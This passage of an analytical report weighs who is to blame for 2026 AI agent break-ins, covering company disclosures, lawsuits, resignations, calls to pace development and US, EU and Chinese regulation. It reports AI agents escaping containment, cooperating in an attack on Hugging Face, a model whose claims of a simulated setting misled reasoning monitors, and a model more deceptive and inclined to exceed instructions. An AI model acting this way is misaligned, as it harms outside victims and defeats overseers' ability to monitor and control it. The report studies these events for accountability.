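OpenAI made its fastest disclosure after the victim had already announced the attack, so it had less to gain from silence. Anthropic took so long to disclose the January incident because it did not know about it, and it published the case within weeks of finding it. Google has less of an excuse for its delay. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reported that Google kept its incidents quiet for months. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) reported that Google confirmed them in September in response to a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic had already urged other developers in July to review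 their tests.

The incidents differed more in scale. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack, whereas Anthropic found no attempt by its agents to coordinate. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages came from training its agents to work in teams, so the difference partly reflects how it built its models. But OpenAI's containment was arguably better than its competitors', because its agents had to discover several unknown software flaws to get out, while Anthropic's and Google's agents were already connected to the internet.

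The best reason to single out OpenAI is how it handled warnings. Its staff noticed trouble in late May and late June, but the tests continued. Anthropic's staff are not known to have overruled an alarm, partly because nothing alerted them. A company with better monitoring will have more warnings to ignore, so judging companies only by the warnings they ignored would reward those that monitor less. Even so, OpenAI knew enough by 27 June to stop the evaluation, and it could have done so without waiting for its competitors.

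The companies also gave investigators different levels of access. METR received about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, nearly all from a single week. Anthropic agreed to an eight-week investigation, which METR can ask to extend. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic's terms are much better, but METR needed the company's consent in both cases.

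California's complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling an investigator that the company could not choose. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying the company had "undertaken an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. By then OpenAI had published a technical report and, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026), set out how it would report future incidents. Neither replaces answering a subpoena, and a court has yet to decide whether OpenAI's answers were adequate.

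### Penalties, pauses and inquiries

California is asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, surrender of any resulting profits, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of them, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a business of OpenAI's size. They could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer instead. The court orders probably matter more, because they could require monitoring and isolation that OpenAI would otherwise be free to drop.

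The lawsuit would impose no new obligation on Anthropic, Google or Meta, although it would show them that a state may treat a failed test as a breach of consumer law. Suing only OpenAI is reasonable if it was unusually careless. If all four companies share the same weakness, California would need to sue the others or pass a rule that covers everyone.

In response, OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed its most advanced training and, on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires monitors on tests and training in which its most capable models use tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm.

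Despite these measures, another research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes stricter containment. OpenAI's frontier training now has no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

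By the remedy test, the September episode is evidence that the first repairs were incomplete. OpenAI's conduct also changed under the same chief executive. In June its staff let a test continue after an alarm, but in September the company stopped work for eleven days. Public embarrassment and the new rules came at the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused the change. California's lawsuit cannot have caused it, because Bonta filed the suit six weeks after the pause ended, although he had announced his investigation in September.

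Anthropic and Google changed their procedures too. Anthropic set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and it strengthened its monitoring. But when it tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written claims that its surroundings were simulated also misled the monitors. Google said it had worked with its testing partner to adjust their procedures.

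The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Under the EU's AI Act, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which could far exceed a penalty of $2,500 per violation.

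The Commission's choice of OpenAI and Anthropic has a drawback, because both had published detailed accounts of their incidents and Anthropic had gone looking for its own. If regulators mainly investigate the companies that report most, others will learn to search less thoroughly. Requiring every developer to report break-ins would reduce that risk. The Commission may also lack the power to act. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests of unreleased models.

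## The 2026 resignations and the call to slow development

The break-ins of 2026 also alarmed people who worked for AI companies. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 of these employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. By September, departing researchers, company heads and outside critics were publicly arguing over whether the race or the companies were to blame for the danger.

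### Three resignations

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) says that Coxon had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI and had joined Anthropic only in July, so he had seen little of Anthropic from the inside.

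Coxon blamed the companies but attributed their behaviour partly to competition. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought their safety work was inadequate under such pressure, though *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful systems, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary.

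Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The figure is a personal estimate, but Anthropic can now hardly claim it was unaware of the risk. The companies' main justification for knowingly taking such a risk is the race, so how much blame they deserve depends largely on whether the race leaves them a better option.

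Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that the problem "is not about one particular company" and that competition pushes all frontier developers to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. But he did not consider the outcome inevitable, because people are choosing to build this technology and could choose differently. He thought companies lacked the political support and legal protection to restrain themselves together. He was about to join METR, the independent evaluator, because he doubted that the public would demand restraint without seeing what was happening inside the companies.

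David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, blamed the company's "broken" culture, according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's explanation is compatible with Benton's, because the same competition could ruin one company's culture and only reduce another's safety budget. Resignations are a biased sample of opinion, since satisfied employees rarely leave with a public statement, so Hubinger's reply is useful partly because he stayed.

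### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Within days of the resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and he feared that a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that by 2026 researchers could learn enough from the models for an extra year or two of study to greatly reduce the risk.

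His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access similar to that of employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. A company can take the first step alone, but it needs its competitors to cooperate on the second and governments to carry out the third.

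Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It offered evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, put more weight on the actors. He wrote that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...". He acknowledged that competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argued that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its good practices if these attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested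 in the practice. His evidence is his own experience, and the conclusion reflects well on his company, but a shortage of talented staff could plausibly have this effect.

The second essay also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how quickly AI could take over its own development. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei still opposed a halt, calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

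### Should the leaders of the race set its pace?

The media scholar Dave Karpf agreed that commercial incentives were producing a race to the bottom, but did not want Amodei to design the remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that Anthropic was winning the race and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company. Karpf believed Amodei was sincere but put commercial ambitions first. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

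Karpf also doubted that voluntary evaluators would work. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators paid by Anthropic's investors would not be independent, and those who earned a fifth as much as the staff around them would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. METR, which Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, took no payment for its investigation of OpenAI, but the field is small, as Benton's move from Anthropic to METR shows.

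These are good reasons to make evaluators compulsory, and Amodei wants that too. He disagrees with Karpf mainly about who should write the rules. Karpf would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission hold companies liable for the harm their products cause than let the industry shape its own oversight.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, also preferred liability, but for different reasons. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported his view that product liability should discipline the companies, and that they should slow down without asking for anything in return. He suggested that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves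 from competition. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* had made the same charge against Amodei's earlier proposals, comparing them to letting the makers of patented drugs design an approval process too costly for generic manufacturers.

The accusation of capture fits some of Amodei's measures better than others. Risk assessments and audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and Anthropic already does much of this work. Government power to block releases could keep cheaper competitors off the market. But a compulsory wait before a new model can be used to help build the next would probably set back a leading developer most, because its model is the most useful for that work. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable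 even when they comply with the new rules. A company seeking only protection would be unlikely to ask for either.

Liability alone is a weak remedy for the dangers Coxon and Amodei describe. It works best when victims can identify the harm and the company can pay for it, as with Grok's images. A company that risks a catastrophe could go bankrupt long before it compensated everyone, so the prospect of damages would not make it careful enough.

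### Can one company stop alone?

Sacks and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disagree about almost everything else, but both reject the idea that a company needs its rivals' cooperation before it can slow down. Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, wrote an open letter to people working on AI, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He accepted that company heads face real constraints from shareholders, the profit motive and the race they believe they are in, but he rejected the conclusion that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China. He also rejected each company's claim that only it would use such AI morally, which can be true of at most one company.

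No law forces a company to train its next model, so the claim that no company can stop alone must mean that stopping alone would be pointless or ruinous. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else, though it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), a legal analysis, agreed, noting that tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no developer paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

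OpenAI has since shown that a company can at least hold back a finished product. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model had been more deceptive than earlier ones and more inclined to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described the decision as seemingly unilateral and noted that it had drawbacks for the company. OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

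This is weaker evidence about whether a company could stop developing AI. OpenAI kept the underlying model for use in later versions and had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by early December. The delay was far shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. A deceptive model is also a poor product, especially for a company under scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for the delay. Jackson argued that a government should make such decisions, because a competitor might take a cautious company's customers.

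Altman quickly matched Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators, which is evidence that unilateral steps can spread. But a developer gives up much less by hosting evaluators than by delaying development. Nobody will know whether restraint that requires a larger sacrifice also spreads until a leading developer slows down substantially and waits to see whether others follow.

Amodei's own theory makes it harder to call unilateral restraint pointless. If competitors copy Anthropic's good practices to attract staff, some might also copy a slower pace. He accepts that the Race to the Top works, though less powerfully, even for a company that is not in front. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, inferred that the company need not race to superintelligence to influence the others. Anthropic could also slow down by as much as its lead without letting anyone overtake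 it. But it cannot see its competitors' unreleased models, so it does not know exactly how large that lead is.

The financial pressure is strong. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and Goldman Sachs expected more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years. New shareholders will expect better models. But the companies chose to seek those shareholders, and Amodei could have postponed Anthropic's listing, so it is a poor excuse for haste. He has also written of the possibility that AI cannot be built safely: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". So he thinks stopping alone is possible, but that the danger does not yet justify it.

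### Can companies lawfully stop together?

US antitrust law is a more definite obstacle to a joint pause. It prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warned that a court might put a joint pause in that group, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products. A company that pauses by itself, even under public pressure, runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement.

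Even if a court did weigh benefits and harms, it might not count safety as a benefit. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. For a pause to be effective, the companies would need to commit themselves, notify one another when a model failed a test, verify that the others had stopped and penalise anyone who cheated. These steps would also help to prove that the companies had made an agreement. Felstead thought a scheme in which each company signed a separate contract with a common auditor would be easier to defend, though still risky.

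Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety discussions between competitors. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business was then called, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they relied almost entirely on public statements and did not allege that the safety concerns were fake. They cited Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal danger. They also cited Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and his policy chief's confirmation that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

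The suit gives company lawyers a real reason for caution, though anyone can file a claim, sound or not. Critics of the waiver think the companies are exaggerating the obstacle. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller wrote that existing law already gives companies several ways to work together on safety, with varying degrees of protection. When the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked antitrust experts, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

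Amodei described a narrow exemption, but according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad one. A broad exemption could let them coordinate on matters that raise their profits without improving safety. An American exemption would also not protect them in the EU, which abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

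Antitrust law therefore seriously obstructs a binding joint pause, but it does not stop a company from slowing down alone, admitting evaluators or publishing its test results. Congress could remove the obstacle, without relying on a private deal between companies, by requiring every developer to stop at a defined danger threshold. Felstead argued that nobody could plausibly call compliance with such a law a conspiracy. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

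### Responsibility inside a harmful structure

Employees have much less power than company heads or legislators, but they still contribute to the result. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young examined positions like theirs in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). One of her main examples was sweatshop clothing. Shoppers, retailers and factory owners may all follow accepted rules, and none of them could end the exploitation alone, but together they keep it going.

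Young distinguished two kinds of responsibility. Under what she called the liability model, investigators identify who caused a past wrong and usually absolve everyone else. Under her "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking, does not imply guilt, and can be met only by acting with others. She still applied the liability model to people who commit identifiable wrongs.

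Young argues that how much a person should do depends on their power over the structure, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise with others. A chief executive has the most power. A senior AI researcher has less but can often afford to resign, and the 1,100 signatures on the July letter are evidence that employees can organise. By Young's criteria, senior researchers should do more than a junior employee whose visa or family depends on the job.

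Young also described how people avoid this responsibility, for example by treating a social process as a force of nature. Coxon observed something like this among his colleagues. In remarks that Bengio quotes from Time magazine, Coxon described "almost resignation" among people who accept that the race is happening and try only to make their own work as safe as possible.

In a foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that people who neglect a forward-looking duty for long enough must deserve blame. Otherwise they could always promise to do better and never answer for failing to. The objection is persuasive when applied to company heads who have warned of extinction for years. Young's model also fits frontier AI less well than it fits the clothing industry, because a few companies make the important decisions and outsiders can often identify who made them. Ordinary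 liability therefore covers more of the conduct.

### Would a worse person take the job?

Many employees who share Coxon's fears have a reason to stay. Benton wrote that safety researchers he knew feared that less conscientious people would replace them if they left, and that they might take part in enormous harm if they stayed. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, hears of a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work more zealously. Williams thought a utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, would tell George to accept. He objected that this treats George's deepest convictions as just one more item to weigh, when people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do.

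The argument has the same form as the replacement test, but that test only helps to explain why a failure happened. Someone who could have been replaced can still be to blame, just as a getaway driver is guilty even if the gang could easily have hired another one.

Even someone who cares only about results has reasons to doubt the argument. Karpf noted that competitors were offering top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. Companies would not pay so much for people they could easily replace, so the departure of a leading researcher probably slows the work at least a little. The effect is smaller if the researcher joins a competitor, and the departure may even speed up the work if the researcher founds a new competitor, as the people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic did.

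The argument is also stronger for some jobs than for others. Benton worked on safety, and a careless replacement might have missed a danger he would have caught. A careful pretraining researcher has fewer chances to prevent harm, because the job is to make models more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024, told Mills that people involved in scaling up AI "are doing something wrong".

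Bengio asked everyone who puts safety first to leave the AI companies. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but thought that safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He has an interest in the matter because he founded LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI, and invited his readers to join such efforts. His advice could also leave the companies with less careful staff if only the most careful employees follow it.

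The response to Coxon suggests that employees who resign and those who stay can help each other. Paddo argued that Coxon's posts spread so widely because current employees confirmed them. The resignation drew attention that an internal complaint would not have, and Hubinger could vouch for what Coxon said because he still worked at the company.

Individual resignations also leave out collective action, the option Young's theory recommends most. In 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave together, and their ousted chief executive was back within days. A company can replace one researcher with someone less scrupulous, but it could not quickly replace most of its staff. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* appealed to the government. If they made a similar threat to their employers over safety, the argument that somebody worse would take the job would be much weaker.

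## Governments in the United States, the European Union and China

Nearly everyone in the argument over slowing AI wanted governments to act, though they disagreed about how. Scientists and company heads had warned governments for years, but by late 2026 governments had made few binding rules for the most powerful models. If a regime explanation is right and particular governments are at fault, the failure should stop at a border or when a new government takes over. The United States, the European Union and China are different enough to test whether it stops at a border, and the change of American president in January 2025 helps to test whether it stops with a new government.

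### California's veto and its second attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and required outside audits from 2026.

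Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That argument supports covering more models, but the veto left California without such a law for models of any size.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require audits or a means of shutting a model down, and it does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

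### Washington under two presidents

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS describes a sharp shift from governing AI's risks to making sure the United States wins a global race, particularly against China.

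The administration and its allies in Congress then tried to stop the states from filling the gap with their own laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an order that gave the attorney general power to sue states over AI laws, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). The order also revived the idea of withholding federal money from states with such laws. The law firm MoFo (2025) noted that the White House had delayed and revised the order after opposition in Congress, including from Republicans.

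A bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026 would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ArcaMax reported that, in return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks, which California already required. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, objected that a national standard should protect people at least as well as the state laws it overrides.

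By then the administration had begun to change course. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It tells federal agencies to strengthen their own cybersecurity and sets up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Duque (2026), in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*, described visible disagreement inside the administration and wrote that the White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May.

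Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and suggested it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that federal officials had vetted.

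In early August the administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The centre is a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump, but the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI supports its view, because a company that has seen the government shut off a competitor's product is unlikely to treat a request as optional.

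On 29 September Trump also signed a safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported Clayton's appointment. On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor. The accord carries no penalties for missing that date (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

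By early December members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for frontier AI. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
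| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Regulators could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally and before it releases the model, and would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and it has only one Republican backer. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Trahan dropped the override from her earlier plan, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

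The change from Biden to Trump ended a binding duty to report and turned federal policy against regulation for a year and a half. But Congress passed no general law on frontier models under either president. Both collected voluntary promises, Biden from seven companies in July 2023 and Trump from six in 2026. Both also relied on powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. Biden based his reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, and Trump used export controls. Any president can quickly undo such policies, as Trump did with the reporting duty on his first day.

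### Europe's law and its delays

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of large language models. The proposal regulated AI by its use, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The law came into force in August 2024.

Since 2 August 2025, anyone who offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models that pose this risk must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious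 incidents and protect the models from theft.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, although it still has to meet the legal duties in some other way. Companies competing in the same market under the same law therefore responded differently.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI but not those for general-purpose models. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any delay, but in November the Commission proposed one. It said the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and it wanted to reduce costs and make European business more competitive. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to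 move most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. They also gave some companies a few extra months to mark AI-generated content.

The missing standards were a real obstacle, since a company can't easily follow a rule before anyone has specified how to measure compliance. But the Commission had requested those standards, and the delay also suited the companies that had lobbied for it. A change of leader cannot explain the reversal, because Ursula von der Leyen headed the Commission when it proposed the law and when it proposed the delay.

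The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them at EU level. On 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order developers to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

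### What China's rules leave out

China acted faster. The Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* with six other agencies in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT appeared. Services open to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, take steps against discrimination and label generated images and video. Those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

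A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 shows what regulators look for. It lists 31 risks, mostly about prohibited content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer.

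A model can pass these tests and still be able to design a biological weapon or break out of a sandbox. The *Interim Measures* do not require tests for such dangers. They also exempt research and internal use if the developer does not offer the service to the public in mainland China. China's published guidance on severe risks, including loss of control, is not binding.

China also softened its rules for the sake of industry. The first draft, in April 2023, covered research and development and required developers to ensure that training data was accurate. After companies and academics commented, the final version exempted research that does not reach the public and required developers only to take effective steps to improve the data. The final version's opening articles call for equal weight on development and security.

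| Rules | Main duties | Models that the public cannot use |
|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | Voluntary testing under a secret framework; voluntary accord | Government may see some before release |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| EU AI Act | Test for and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Lawyers disagree because of an exemption for research |
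| China's *Interim Measures* | Control content and pass a security assessment | Exempt |

The last column counts against the regime explanation under the recurrence test. The worst break-ins of 2026 involved models still in testing, and China's communist government, the democratic European Union and two American administrations all lacked clear, binding rules for how developers should contain such models. The political systems do explain other differences. China's rules put censorship first because its government fears dissent, and American policy can change within a day because so much of it depends on the president.

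### Four systemic causes

Many people blame the speed of the technology. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act agree. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom said that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with", according to Capitol Releases, a collection of congressional press statements. Freedman promotes independent verifiers as an alternative to detailed legislation, so the argument helps his cause, but the record in Congress supports it. Eleven AI bills cleared committees in the summer of 2026, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Senate was in recess until 14 September while reports of escaped agents accumulated (Irwin,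 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

Some of this slowness was a choice. China regulated chatbots in eight months, and the Commerce Department took ten days after Trump's order to force two models off the market. Amodei recalled that Anthropic favoured transparency rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and premature legislation might have missed them. This reasonable concern reflects the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects. But a government that follows a company's advice to wait for better evidence cannot blame its delay only on the speed of events.

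Officials also depend on companies to tell them about incidents. OpenAI's agents took over a German website in May 2026, and its executives reportedly knew for weeks before the public learned of it in September. Even mandatory reporting can miss important cases. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the federal draft of June 2026 with the laws of California and New York. The state laws generally require companies to report a loss of control only if it causes actual harm, such as death or injury. The federal draft did not require harm, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, which the state laws cover. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it in California unless it met the conditions for deception.

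Governments can partly reduce this dependence. Biden's order required companies to report some of the missing information, and the EU can now demand it. But governments that lack facts about frontier AI have often chosen not to ask for them or, like the United States in January 2025, have stopped asking.

Companies also spend heavily to influence lawmakers. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. The campaign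 groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels.

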